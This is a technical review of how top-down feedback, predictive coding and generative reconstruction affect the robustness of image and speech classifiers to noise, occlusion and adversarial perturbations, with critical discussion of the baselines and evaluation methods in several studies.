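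Adversarial attacks also succeeded somewhat less often over successive timesteps, with some reversals. One of the attacks, HopSkipJump, helps check for gradient masking because it uses only the network's decisions and no gradients, but Choksi and colleagues ran it on only 100 images and against EfficientNetB0 alone. They describe both networks as far less robust than networks with the best adversarial defences.

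ResNets were harder to improve. Feedback always made them more robust to noise when its coefficients were tuned separately for each type of noise, but the researchers struggled to find one set that worked for all types. A network in use would need such a set, or some way to recognise the noise and adjust the coefficients to it.

### How much feedback each noise level calls for

In *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021) studied when feedback is useful. They trained the feedforward and feedback weights on clean images, froze them, and then optimised only the coefficients of the update equation, starting afresh for each type and level of noise. If predictions from higher layers are more useful in noisy conditions, the optimised coefficient of the feedback term should increase with noise.

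It did so in a small network with three convolutional layers, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) and an EfficientNetB0 on ImageNet. For ResNet18, the noise came from CIFAR100-C, which applies 19 corruptions at five levels to the CIFAR-100 images. The coefficient of the error-correction term also grew with the noise in all three networks.

Using one set of coefficients for all of ResNet18 improved accuracy consistently but marginally. When each block had its own set, accuracy rose by around 6% on average at the highest corruption level. For EfficientNetB0, the gain was above 20% under the heaviest Gaussian noise and above 15% when random black and white pixels replaced 30% of the image. These gains are much larger than Predify's, but the coefficients were fitted to the same type and level of noise used to test the network.

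The feedback coefficient also varied with depth. It was largest in the second of ResNet18's five blocks and in the first or second of EfficientNetB0's eight, and it approached zero in the higher blocks. Alamia and colleagues conclude that predictions help most when they reach early visual features. However, Predify's tuned coefficients for EfficientNetB0 peak in the fifth block. This may be because Choksi and colleagues tuned each block separately and then combined the results, whereas Alamia and colleagues optimised all blocks together. The location of the peak may also depend on the noise.

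In the small network, Alamia and colleagues removed the feedback and error-correction terms one at a time, each time re-optimising the remaining coefficients so that they could compensate. Without feedback, the error-correction coefficient was double its value in the full model, but accuracy still fell at higher noise levels, especially under Gaussian noise. Without error correction, the feedback coefficient still grew with the noise, as in the full model. Feedback therefore matters more than error correction for accuracy in heavy noise.

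Removing the feedback term eliminated only some of the feedback, though. The error-correction term compares a layer's activity with a prediction that the decoder computes from the layer above. A network without the feedback term therefore still uses its decoders, but only to adjust the higher layer.

For adversarial robustness, the researchers set the coefficients by hand, ran every network for ten timesteps, and measured the median size of the perturbation needed to change the answer to a chosen wrong one:

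| Terms in the update | Robustness to the attacks |
|---|---|
| Feedforward only | Baseline |
| Feedforward and error correction | About the same as the baseline |
| Feedforward, memory and feedback | Better than the baseline |
| Feedforward, memory, feedback and error correction | Better than the baseline, but slightly worse than without error correction |

They suggest that this happens because prediction errors emphasise the perturbation, which the decoders never learned to reproduce. The example with one unit per block shows the same conflict, since error correction moved the activity back towards the noisy input. Both attacks in this experiment used gradients, so the experiment does not independently check for gradient masking.

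### Speech and grasping

Predictive feedback has also improved a network that identifies speech. Fang, Shook and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Dynamics Improve Noise Robustness in a Deep Network Model of the Human Auditory System*, added it to a feedforward network, which then identified speech more accurately under several types of noise and had less noisy internal activity. The feedforward network had already been trained on noisy speech, so feedback provided a benefit beyond that training. The image classifiers in Predify, except the robust EfficientNetB0, had no comparable training, so feedback had more errors to correct.

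*Predictive coding explains asymmetric connectivity in the brain* (2026) tested a network that finds where to grasp an object. After 15 timesteps, the network was more accurate under Gaussian noise at every strength tested, from 0.25 to 1.0, but slightly less accurate without noise. Predify's two classifiers also lost some accuracy on clean images.

### Filling in missing pixels

A missing pixel differs from a noisy one because the network can know which pixels are missing and ignore their values. Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Bidirectional predictive coding*, built a network that can replace them with its own predictions. Both the layer above and the layer below predict the activity of each middle layer. The network reduces a single quantity, its energy:

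energy = (g/2)·(sum of squared top-down errors) + (h/2)·(sum of squared bottom-up errors)

The constants g and h balance the two kinds of error, because top-down errors are typically much larger. To classify an image, the network makes a feedforward pass and then changes the activity of its free units step by step to lower the energy. Missing pixels start at zero and can change, while the other pixels stay fixed.

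Suppose one unit r predicts the same value for two pixels, and only the top-down errors count. One pixel is present and has the value 1, while the other is missing and starts at 0. The error is smallest when r is 0.5. The missing pixel then moves to 0.5, the best r becomes 0.75, and both continue towards 1. By the end, the missing pixel matches the prediction and no longer counts as evidence for 0. Convergence is slower if four pixels are missing for each one present, because r starts at only 0.2 and reaches 0.36 in the next round. This is why Oliviers and colleagues used 600,000 steps for incomplete images, compared with 100 for complete ones.

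They removed random pixels from MNIST digits and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The comparison networks had the same layer sizes but predicted in only one direction:

| Network | MNIST, full images | Fashion-MNIST, full images | Effect of missing pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | 98.1% | 89.2% | Accuracy stays high with up to 80% missing |
| Top-down predictions only | 83.5% | 77.0% | Accuracy holds up reasonably but is lower overall |
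| Bottom-up predictions only | 98.4% | 89.7% | Accuracy drops sharply beyond 50% missing |
| Ordinary feedforward network | 98.5% | 89.7% | Accuracy drops sharply beyond 50% missing |

The bidirectional network is slightly less accurate than the feedforward one on complete images, so its advantage on incomplete ones cannot come from better overall accuracy. The network with only top-down predictions is about 15 points less accurate on complete MNIST images, yet it also tolerates missing pixels. Both results suggest that top-down prediction causes this tolerance.

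This test favours networks that fill in missing pixels, however. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so a missing pixel set to zero is mid-grey, while the background of a digit is black. The feedforward network therefore received digits covered in grey dots that were absent from its training images. Filling the gaps with black, or training the network on images with missing pixels, would have made a stronger baseline. Random removal also leaves some pixels in every part of the image. A solid patch of the same total area could hide the one stroke that distinguishes two digits, and a network would then have to fill in that stroke from its expectations alone.

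### Could iteration alone explain the gains?

These networks process an image many times, and extra processing can help even without a top-down signal. In Predify, however, repetition alone has no effect. With λ and α both at zero, the update is β·F(eₙ₋₁) + (1 − β)·eₙ. After the first pass, eₙ already equals F(eₙ₋₁), so every block keeps its original activity however many timesteps the network runs. The network can't average out the noise either, because it receives the same noisy image each time. Any change in accuracy must come from the feedback term, the error-correction term or both.

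The same reasoning weakens one comparison in the study by Oliviers and colleagues. The network with only bottom-up predictions also runs for 600,000 steps, but its first pass sets each layer to exactly the value that the layer below predicts, so all its errors are zero and the remaining steps change nothing. It therefore behaves like the ordinary feedforward network. It doesn't control for iteration or show how a network with useful lateral connections would perform.

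A feedforward network might also use the additional parameters and computation equally well. Alamia and colleagues compared their small network with four feedforward networks, one with the same architecture and the others with larger filters, more features or more layers. The networks with predictive feedback were more accurate for every noise type and level. But the feedforward networks were trained only on clean images, while the predictive networks had coefficients fitted to labelled noisy images. A few coefficients are far less flexible than a full set of weights, but fitting a gain for each feedforward layer on the same noisy images would have made the comparison fairer.

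The choice of baseline can strongly affect how much feedback appears to help. An earlier predictive coding network, published by Wen and colleagues in 2018, appeared to improve accuracy on CIFAR-100 from about 60% to more than 70% over successive cycles. When Choksi and colleagues reran the code, small changes to the learning-rate schedule raised the feedforward baseline from about 60% to 70%. Adding normalisation layers raised it to an average of 72% over six runs, level with the recurrent network. The same layers did not improve the recurrent network by a similar amount.

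They also found that the reported improvement over cycles came from seven separately trained networks, each tested only at its final step. A single network performed at chance in its early steps, and its total reconstruction error grew over time, so its accuracy was not evidence that it was reducing prediction errors. Predify avoids this problem by starting from a classifier that already works and following the same network across timesteps.

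It is less clear whether the content of the predictions matters. Feedback could help partly by pulling unusual activity towards an average, whatever the image shows. Alamia and colleagues found that decoders trained to reconstruct activity made the small network more robust than feedback connections trained for classification did, so what the feedback had learned made a difference. This is some evidence against the averaging explanation, but neither they nor Choksi and colleagues ran the more direct test of replacing the feedback with average feedback or feedback from a different image.

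### When the first prediction is wrong

The predictions come from the network's first pass over the noisy image, so the noise affects them too. In the example with one unit per block, a prediction of 1 moved the activity from 2 to about 1.90. That helps if the clean value was 1. But the equation gives the same update if the clean value was 2, and then the wrong prediction moves the activity away from it.

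Two aspects of Predify's design limit the damage. The feedforward term brings the input back at every timestep, and with the preset coefficients a fixed prediction never gets more than a ninth of the weight. The predictions also come from blocks that encode visual features, not from the final classification stage, so a network that labels a wolf as a dog may still predict fur and ears correctly. Stronger feedback offers less protection. In one of the settings that Alamia and colleagues used against adversarial attacks, the feedback coefficient is 0.5 and the feedforward coefficient is 0.3. If we ignore error correction, a fixed prediction would then receive 62.5% of the weight and could outweigh the input.

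Average accuracy gives only a rough idea of how often feedback corrects a wrong answer. Under the heaviest noise in Predify's table, EfficientNetB0 was wrong about 83% of the time after the first pass. Its net gain of 6.6 points amounts to about 8% of those errors, compared with about 1.5% for VGG16, so most wrong answers remained wrong. On clean images, feedback turned at least 1.9% of EfficientNetB0's answers from right to wrong, or one in 40 of those it had originally got right. The true number may be higher, because corrections to other answers would offset further losses in the average. Separating images by whether the first answer was right would show both the corrections and the losses.

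These networks also cannot adjust their reliance on predictions to suit each image. In the experiments by Alamia and colleagues, the feedback coefficient grew with noise because an outside procedure optimised it for each noise level. A network with coefficients optimised for heavy noise would still apply strong feedback to a clean image. The researchers suggest that an attention mechanism could set the coefficients from the input, but they did not build one.

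Alamia and colleagues also suggest starting the network from an expected category and sending its predictions down before the image has any effect. This would separate the expectation from the first pass, and an experimenter could then supply a wrong category and measure the loss in accuracy at each noise level. They left this experiment for future work.

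## Reconstructing the suspected object to guide recognition

A network can also use its guess about the whole object as the top-down signal. It classifies the noisy input, generates an image of what an object of that class should look like, filters the input with that image, and classifies the result. If the guess is "3", the filter keeps the ink where a 3 would have strokes and removes or weakens the rest. Unlike in the layer-by-layer networks above, the guess changes the input, so a wrong guess can remove the evidence against it.

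### Trying every digit as a guess

Wang, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Attentional Neural Network*, built this loop for handwritten digits on noisy backgrounds. Their network turns an image x into features h = σ(W·x), where W contains learned weights and σ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. A vector b marks the guessed digit. Feedback weights U turn b into gates g, which multiply the features before the network reconstructs the image as y:

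g = σ(U·b)

y = σ(W′·(h ⊙ g))

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. The network then keeps the original image's pixels wherever y exceeds a threshold, and an ordinary classifier trained on clean digits classifies the result. Classifying y directly would lose detail, and a wrong guess could turn y into a picture of the wrong digit.

At test time, the network tries all ten digits as guesses. A guess survives if the classifier names the same digit after filtering, and the most confident survivor wins. Wang and colleagues trained one version on random-noise backgrounds and another on backgrounds taken from images, and tested both versions on both:

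| Network | Error with random noise | Error with image backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on random noise | 3.22% | 22.30% |
| Trained on image backgrounds | 6.09% | 15.33% |
| Best earlier method for each test | 4.48% | 12.25% |

The network beat earlier methods on random noise but not on image backgrounds, whose structure makes them more like distractors. When it guessed the wrong digit, it selected the features that digit shared with the right one and built the missing strokes from the background. In one example, it turned a bright patch into a complete digit. Repeating the loop raised the classifier's confidence in both right and wrong guesses, so the researchers used a single pass for these tests.

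With a different classifier, trained on the gated features, a signal that meant only "some digit is present" gave an error of 16.2% on image backgrounds, close to the 15.33% from specific guesses. Training that classifier on 60,000 images reduced the error to 12.1%. A specific guess therefore seems to add little when the task is to separate a digit from its background.

Reconstructing the suspected digit matters more when two digits overlap, because both consist of digit-like strokes. With five passes, the network named at least one digit correctly in 95.46% of 5,000 such pairs and both in 44.62%. Repetition helped here, since a single pass got both digits right in only 36.28% of pairs. Some overlays were ambiguous. In one, a 1 and a 5 together looked like a perfect 8, and the network extracted a plausible digit for each of five different guesses.

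### Making the label and the features agree

A label such as "shirt" contains too little information to generate a particular image, because it doesn't specify details like where the sleeves are. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that the network infers. In the paper's network, CNN-F, these are on/off switches at every layer. A pooling layer, for example, normally keeps only the largest value in each small region. The switches record where that value was, so the feedback can put it back in the same place.

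CNN-F works with three quantities: the image's features h after the first few layers, the label y and the switches z. A generative model gives a probability to each combination. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate of one quantity is its most probable value given the other two. A combination is self-consistent when all three meet this condition:

- ŷ is the most probable label given ĥ and ẑ.
- ĥ is the most probable set of features given ŷ and ẑ.
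- ẑ is the most probable set of switches given ĥ and ŷ.

The network searches for such a combination by updating the estimates in turn:

1. An ordinary forward pass produces a score for each class and sets the switches.
2. A feedback pass generates features g from the scores and switches. Under the model, g is the MAP estimate of the features.
3. The current features move part of the way towards g: new ĥ = ĥ + η·(g − ĥ).
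4. Another forward pass produces new scores and switches, and the cycle repeats.

From the second forward pass on, the feedback also changes the activation functions. Where the feedback is negative, a rectifier with input f outputs max(−f, 0) instead of the usual max(f, 0), so features that have the same sign as the feedback are passed on.

CNN-F gives every class the same prior probability, so it has no bias towards common objects. Huang and colleagues prove that, under this and two other simplifying assumptions, the forward pass computes the correct label probabilities for given features and switches. The cycle can still end at the wrong object, because a wrong label can be consistent with features the network generated from it. The step size η limits this risk by controlling how fast generated features replace the originals. With η = 0.1, the original features still make up 81% of the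 mix after two updates.

### Attacks on CNN-F

After training on clean Fashion-MNIST images alone, CNN-F resisted FGSM and 40-step PGD attacks better than a plain convolutional network did. The advantage grew with the size of the perturbation. Huang and colleagues then gave both networks adversarial training. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, averaged over three runs:

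| Attack | Plain network | CNN-F, answer from the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.09% | 78.68% |
| PGD against the first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% |
| PGD against all passes | 42.31% | 49.35% |
| SPSA against the first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% |
| SPSA against all passes | 66.61% | 51.46% |
| Perturbations computed on the plain network | – | 66.19% |

SPSA estimates the gradient by making small random changes to the image and observing the output, so it works even when the network's own gradient is unusable. Under each network's most damaging attack, CNN-F leads by 6.6 points. On Fashion-MNIST, it leads by at most 2.5 points.

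These tests don't rule out gradient masking. An attack on all passes targets the network's final answer, so it should do more damage than an attack on the first pass, but PGD did no more damage this way. When the feedback reconstructed features from an earlier layer, accuracy was 60.48% under PGD against all passes and only 46.03% under PGD against the first. According to the appendix to *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, the attack on all passes is weak because the attacker must approximate the gradient of the switching activation functions and propagate it through a much deeper computation.

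The SPSA results also cast doubt on CNN-F's 6.6-point lead under PGD. PGD lowered the plain network's accuracy by 24 points more than SPSA did, but it lowered CNN-F's by only 2 points more when the attacks targeted all passes. Under the same SPSA attack, CNN-F was about 15 points less accurate than the plain network. PGD may have lost much of its usual advantage on CNN-F because its gradients were poor, so a better gradient attack could reduce or eliminate the lead.

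For blur and random noise, Huang and colleagues show individual images that the feedback restored, but no accuracy figures.

### Reconstruction as attention

*The attentive reconstruction of objects facilitates robust object recognition* (Ahn, Adeli and Zelinsky, 2024) measured accuracy on corrupted images directly. Its network, ORA, encodes an image into ten slots, one per digit, with 16 units each. The strength of a slot's activity indicates how likely that digit is, and the pattern of activity describes details such as the digit's size and thickness. A decoder turns the strongest slot into an image. ORA learns to classify and reconstruct clean digits, and the reconstructions influence recognition only at test time.

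ORA uses its reconstructions to guide attention in two ways. For spatial attention, it makes a mask from the pixels where the reconstruction exceeds 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppresses everything outside the mask in the next pass. For feature attention, the decoder reconstructs the image from each of the ten slots, and ORA weakens the connections from features to slots whose reconstructions match the image poorly. It repeats this adjustment three times within each pass. Processing stops when ORA is confident enough in one digit, or after five passes.

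It is unclear exactly what the mask filters. Ahn and colleagues mostly describe it as removing noise from the input, but in their methods section they multiply the mask by the reconstruction. In that case, later passes would receive ORA's reconstruction of the digit instead of the original pixels.

ORA and the comparison networks trained only on clean digits. The results on MNIST-C are averages over five trainings, and the last column covers the eight corruptions that mainly affect shape:

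| Network | Encoder | All of MNIST-C | Shape corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORA | 18 layers | 91.84% | 96.24% |
| Feedforward | 18 layers | 81.94% | 86.43% |
| ORA | 2 layers | 88.32% | 92.82% |
| Feedforward | 2 layers | 88.94% | 91.80% |
| CapsNet | its own | 75.14% | 81.87% |

ORA beat the feedforward network by about ten points with 18 layers but had no advantage on the full set with two layers. The fairest comparison is probably between the best ORA and the best feedforward network, where ORA leads by 2.9 points. ORA has more parameters (4.6 million against 2.8 million with 18 layers), but size alone is unlikely to explain its lead because the larger feedforward network did worse than the smaller one. CapsNet, which also learns to reconstruct digits but doesn't use the reconstructions as feedback, did worst.

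Switching off spatial masking in the 18-layer ORA lowered accuracy by more than six points. This ablation is more informative than most because ORA was trained without the mask, so removing it returns the network to its training conditions. Switching off feature attention did not significantly change accuracy, but ORA then needed more passes to reach a confident answer.

Ahn and colleagues give conflicting figures for how often masking corrects a wrong first guess, with over 90% in one passage and about 6% in another. On the full MNIST-C set, a six-point gain in accuracy would mean that errors fell from about 14% to 8%, so masking would have corrected a net two in five or so wrong first guesses. The 6% would fit this gain if it were a share of all images.

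For natural images, ORA and a ResNet-50 were trained on 16 broad ImageNet categories, such as dog and car, and tested on ImageNet-C. They performed similarly under mild corruption. Under stronger corruption, ORA scored more than 7 points higher on average and up to 35 points higher with Gaussian noise, but the ResNet did better on pixelated images. This evidence is weaker than the digit results because each network was trained only once. ORA also had nearly three times as many parameters and learned from object outlines supplied by a separate segmentation network.

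### Comparison with people

Ahn and colleagues also asked more than 140 students to press a key as soon as they recognised a corrupted digit. The students took an average of 985 milliseconds for digits that took ORA one pass, 1,170 for two or three passes and 1,265 for four or five. Across images, ORA's number of passes had a correlation of 0.33 with human response times, so it accounts for about 11% of the variation in those times. This fits the idea that people reconstruct objects, but any model that takes longer on degraded digits could show a similar correlation.

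ORA made some errors that the feedforward network did not. It read a 4 as a 9 after joining specks of noise into a line, and a 1 as a 7 after treating a zigzag as part of the digit. In a second experiment, 184 students saw digits that both networks had misread in different ways and chose the error they thought a person would be more likely to make. They favoured ORA's errors for every corruption tested, by about two to one for fog. The students judged plausibility, so the experiment doesn't show that people make these errors.

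### An ambiguous 3

A 3 and a 5 share most of their strokes, but the upper vertical stroke is on the right in a 3 and on the left in a 5. Suppose a noisy image shows a 3 whose upper vertical stroke has faded to a brightness of 0.6, and noise has added 0.5 where a 5 would have its stroke. Noise elsewhere in the image determines whether the network first guesses 3 or 5. The table shows the input to the second pass after each guess. It assumes sharp reconstructions and, for CNN-F, uses pixels in place of features and sets η to 0.1.

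| | Upper right (stroke of a 3) | Upper left (stroke of a 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Mask from the right guess, 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mask from the wrong guess, 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| CNN-F update towards 3 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| CNN-F update towards 5 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| CNN-F update towards 60% 5 and 40% 3 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The second pass receives a clearer 3 if the guess was right, but if it was wrong, a sharp mask deletes the real stroke and leaves a convincing 5. Even CNN-F's small step then makes the false stroke slightly stronger than the real one.

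The 2014 network can recover because it filters the original image separately for every digit. The mask for a 3 leaves a stroke of 0.6 and the mask for a 5 leaves one of 0.5, so the classifier should be somewhat more confident in the 3. Wang and colleagues found that under heavy noise many guesses could have equally low confidence, in which case this comparison fails.

In CNN-F, the feedback uses the scores of all the classes. If 5 leads 3 by only 60% to 40%, the generated image contains both strokes and the real stroke stays ahead, as the last row shows. This doesn't help when the network is confident in a wrong guess.

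ORA's mask can correct a wrong guess if the noise that caused it lies outside the reconstructed digit and the real stroke survives the masking. The stroke can survive because the reconstruction depends on the particular image and may be blurred, and the mask keeps any pixel where the reconstruction is above 0.1. Feature attention also helps, because it compares the reconstructions with the image. In this example the squared error over the two areas is 0.41 for the 3 and 0.61 for the 5, so ORA would weaken the connections to the slot for 5. It never reduces a connection below a quarter of its strength, so a rejected digit can return. Ahn and colleagues show one 3 that ORA first read as a 5 and corrected after masking. On another, more ambiguous 3, its answer alternated between 3 and 5.

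### Diffusion models as the generator

Recent systems replace the small decoder with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. This network has learned in detail what images usually look like, so it can restore a corrupted image without a guess about the object. In *SteeringTTA*, Yu, Oh and colleagues (2025) measured how much a guess about the object helps.

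Their method runs four restorations of the same image in parallel. It takes the classifier's most probable classes for the corrupted image, adding classes until their combined probability reaches 70%. Early in the restoration it favours versions that keep the probability within this group, and later it favours versions that the classifier assigns confidently to a single class. The final answer averages the classifier's probabilities for the original and restored images. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the accuracies were:

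| Restoration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 18.41% |
| Diffusion model without a class guess | 31.07% |
| Guided by the classifier's guesses | 31.57% |
| Guided by the true label | 33.45% |

Restoration without a guess provided nearly all of the benefit. In a single run, the classifier's guesses added half a point of accuracy, or about 38 correct answers among 7,500 corrupted images. Even using the true label added only 2.4 points on average, although it added 7.3 on the noise corruptions. On fog, all three kinds of restoration reduced accuracy, from 21.4% to between 18.2% and 18.6%.

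Nurko, Benita and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits*, obtained much larger gains by training the interaction. One diffusion model restores the image while another restores the classifier's scores, and each uses the other's current estimate. The classifier itself doesn't change. They tested three schedules for exchanging the estimates, which required about 2, 7 and 10 times as many network evaluations as ordinary diffusion. With 30% of the pixels replaced by noise, the accuracies were:

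| Images | No restoration | Restoration without class scores | Coupled restoration, three schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.9% | 60.4% | 71.6–82.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0% | 60.4% | 68.5–71.9% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes at 32 × 32 pixels | 1.0% | 50.6% | 58.1–65.5% |

The gains may come from the class scores improving the restored image, or from the second diffusion model learning to correct the classifier's mistakes on restored images. Restoring the image once, using only the first scores, and then running the second model would help separate these effects. On CIFAR-10, restoring the scores from the corrupted image alone did not help, with accuracy at 10.4%, so the second model needs a restored image. Both models learned from pairs of clean and corrupted images, so the gains may not extend to corruptions unlike those used in training.

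The guess again contributed little on speech with recorded background noise. The recogniser Whisper got 14.02% of words wrong without restoration, 10.04% after ordinary restoration and 9.75% with the best coupled schedule.

Nurko and colleagues illustrate the effect of the class scores with a noisy 8. Ordinary restoration left out its upper-left stroke, and the classifier labelled the result a 2. The coupled models restored the stroke, and the classifier labelled the result an 8. If the digit had been a 2 and the scores had wrongly favoured 8, the same guidance could have added a stroke that the original digit lacked.

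## Feedback connections trained for the task

A network can also learn its feedback connections the way it learns its other weights, by adjusting them to reduce classification errors. Researchers then don't specify what the top-down signal contains. It could be a prediction, a guess about the object or something with no simple description, so they have to run experiments to find out what it does.

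Such a network processes the same image over several time steps. Let x be the image, h₁ and h₂ the activity of a lower and a higher layer, and f the activation function. The lower layer's update is

new h₁ = f(W·x + L·old h₁ + T·old h₂)

where W, L and T are the bottom-up, lateral and top-down weights. For training, researchers unroll the network, which means treating the time steps as stages of one long feedforward network that reuses the same weights. The error flows back through all the stages, and T changes in whatever direction would have made the answers more accurate. Setting T to zero leaves only lateral recurrence and setting L to zero leaves only feedback, so the two are easy to compare.

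### Lateral and top-down connections on digits

Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, made this comparison with networks of two convolutional layers. The recurrent networks ran for four steps and the feedforward ones for one. The study also included two larger feedforward networks to control for size. One had twice as many features, and the other had larger kernels, so that each of its units received input from a 5 × 5 patch instead of 3 × 3.

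The networks classified handwritten digits with added Gaussian noise and computer-generated digits covered by debris made of fragments of other digits. In another task, they named five overlapping digits. The table gives the percentage of errors. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is twice that of the pixel values.

| Network | Parameters | No noise | Ratio 1 | Ratio 0.5 | Heavy debris | Five digits |
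|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 9,898 | 2.99 | 13.01 | 39.04 | 75.63 | 19.57 |
| Feedforward, more features | 38,218 | 2.42 | 10.59 | 35.15 | 68.49 | 16.50 |
| Feedforward, larger kernels | 26,794 | 1.43 | 4.04 | 17.44 | 29.58 | 13.97 |
| Top-down | 19,114 | 0.95 | 1.82 | 8.69 | 17.01 | 15.80 |
| Lateral | 28,330 | 0.95 | 2.01 | 11.51 | 11.13 | 12.31 |
| Lateral and top-down | 37,546 | 0.95 | 1.96 | 8.85 | 9.32 | 11.50 |

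Under the heaviest noise, the top-down network made about a quarter fewer errors than the lateral one. It had fewer parameters and the same error without noise, so neither size nor clean accuracy explains the difference. Spoerer and colleagues had expected that recurrence would not help with such noise. They reasoned that the best linear filter for detecting a fixed feature, such as an edge, remains the best when independent noise is added to every pixel.

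With distractors, the order reversed. Lateral connections were better than top-down ones under debris, and on five overlapping digits the top-down network did worse than the feedforward network with larger kernels. Spoerer and colleagues suggest that these tasks require information from neighbouring parts of the image. Lateral connections and larger kernels supply it directly, whereas in the top-down network it has to pass through the higher layer. Adding top-down connections to lateral ones still reduced the error under heavy debris, from 11.13% to 9.32%.

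These results probably concern noise that the networks were trained on. The paper doesn't explicitly say that the training digits were noisy, but it describes adding noise to the MNIST images in general, not just to the test set. For debris, it states that training and testing used the same conditions. The networks therefore learned to classify degraded digits, which is easier than handling a corruption absent from training. Networks trained on heavy debris also misclassified some digits without debris. The error rate on these was 3.10% for the top-down network and 0.34% for the feedforward network with larger kernels.

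Each result also comes from a single trained network. The statistical test compared the errors of two networks image by image, so it shows that those two networks differ, but not that the difference would remain if they were retrained from other random seeds.

### Feedback needs dropout

Greco and colleagues addressed several of these problems. They trained networks with three convolutional layers on clean CIFAR-10 images and ran them for ten steps. All the networks had lateral connections, and half also had feedback from the top layer to the bottom one. The networks without feedback had more features per layer to keep the sizes similar, with 1.57 million parameters compared to 1.59 million in the networks with feedback.

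Half the networks of each kind were trained with dropout, which silences each unit with a probability of one-half at every step to keep the network from relying too much on any one unit. In these networks, dropout also affected the activity that the lateral and feedback connections carried to the next step. Each of the four combinations had ten networks. All four reached about 70% accuracy on clean images, though accuracy was slightly higher without feedback.

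The researchers then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, to between 5% and 95% of the pixels. Without dropout, the networks with feedback did worse than those without it as the noise increased. They reached a lower peak accuracy and lost more of it over the remaining steps. With dropout, the opposite was true, and the networks with both feedback and dropout were the most accurate.

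A plausible explanation is that without dropout, the bottom layer learns to depend on precise feedback patterns that occur only with clean images. Noise then corrupts the feedback as well as the image. A network trained with dropout has to use feedback with half the units missing, so it may tolerate other disturbances better. If so, training feedback without dropout or similar noise could make it look useless when it isn't. Greco and colleagues suggest that this is why some earlier studies found little benefit.

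In the adversarial test, feedback helped against strong attacks even without dropout, though combining the two again worked best. The benefit without dropout conflicts with the paper's statement that there was no evidence of feedback alone providing robustness. The attack method was also weak, because the researchers computed FGSM perturbations on a separate two-layer network and applied the same images to all the networks. This avoids gradient masking but provides little evidence of how the networks would handle perturbations designed specifically for them.

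The noise test has a different weakness. The networks received new noise at every step, so averaging over the ten steps could reduce its standard deviation from 0.8 to about 0.25, if we ignore the clipping of pixel values. Networks without feedback could also average through their lateral connections, but feedback gives a network another way to carry information between steps. Averaging can't explain the adversarial result, because those images were the same at every step.

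A network with feedback also has an extra convolutional layer, which combines the top-down signal with the bottom-up one, so even the bottom-up signal gets more processing. A control network could keep this layer but give it an earlier state of the bottom layer instead of the top layer's activity. Comparing the two networks would show how much of the benefit requires information from higher layers.

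Feedback with dropout also made the networks faster. When networks stopped as soon as their answers were certain enough, those with both features took about half as many steps as those with neither, but were about 10% less accurate. Greco and colleagues call this a better trade-off, based on a score that weights speed and accuracy equally, though someone who cared mainly about accuracy would choose differently.

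### A low-dimensional explanation

To explain the robustness, Greco and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimensionality of the bottom layer's activity, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe how the activity varies from image to image. This number can be far smaller than the number of units. For example, points along a curved wire in a room each have three coordinates, but together they have an intrinsic dimensionality of one.

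Their method estimates the number of dimensions, d, from the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. The fraction of points for which this ratio is more than r is approximately r^(−d). For r = 2, that is about half the points on a line, but only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

Among networks with dropout, the bottom-up signal had lower dimensionality in those with feedback than in those without, whether the images were clean, noisy or adversarial. Combining this signal with the feedback lowered the dimensionality further. The researchers conclude that feedback confines the activity to a small set of patterns, which makes it harder for noise to change the activity in a misleading way.

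The evidence that low dimensionality explains the robustness of feedback networks is mixed. Part of the difference in dimensionality between networks with and without feedback arises because dropout greatly raised it in those without feedback. Under Gaussian noise, feedback networks with dropout were more robust than those without it, even though their combined activity had a higher dimensionality. Low dimensionality alone therefore doesn't predict which network is more robust. Projecting the activity of a network without feedback onto fewer directions would test the explanation directly.

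A related analysis measured the distance between the average activity for each pair of classes. The pattern of distances in the combined signal resembled the top-down signal's pattern more than the bottom-up signal's, at every step and on all three kinds of image. Dropout generally strengthened this resemblance. So what the top layer had computed one step earlier strongly influenced the bottom layer. Since the analysis used class averages, it doesn't show what happened on images where the top layer had started with the wrong answer.

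### Improving the first pass

Feedback can also change what the bottom-up connections learn. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, added three feedback loops and lateral connections to the image classifier VGG16 and fine-tuned it on clean ImageNet images. During training, each image went through a first pass and four more with feedback. They tested the network on noisy images after each pass. The noise level is the width of the noise distribution as a percentage of the range of pixel values.

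| Noise level | VGG16 | New network, first pass | New network, after four more passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.08% | 71.65% | 71.74% |
| 30 | 39.05% | 43.33% | 43.69% |
| 40 | 23.97% | 28.58% | 29.12% |
| 50 | 12.98% | 17.97% | 18.20% |

At the highest noise level, 96% of the improvement was present on the first pass, before any feedback. On that pass, the network has the same structure and number of parameters as VGG16. The pattern was the same for vehicles partly hidden by other objects, where accuracy was 34.5% for VGG16, 50.0% for the new network on its first pass and 50.7% after four more passes.

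Training with feedback loops changed the network's bottom-up weights, even though ablating the loops afterwards would suggest that feedback hardly matters. Yan and colleagues found that the average activity for different classes was further apart, relative to its spread, starting at the earliest layer that had received feedback. Noisy image patches were also more likely to produce the same type of activity as their clean versions. The researchers suggest that feedback during training guided the lower layers towards features that matter for recognition.

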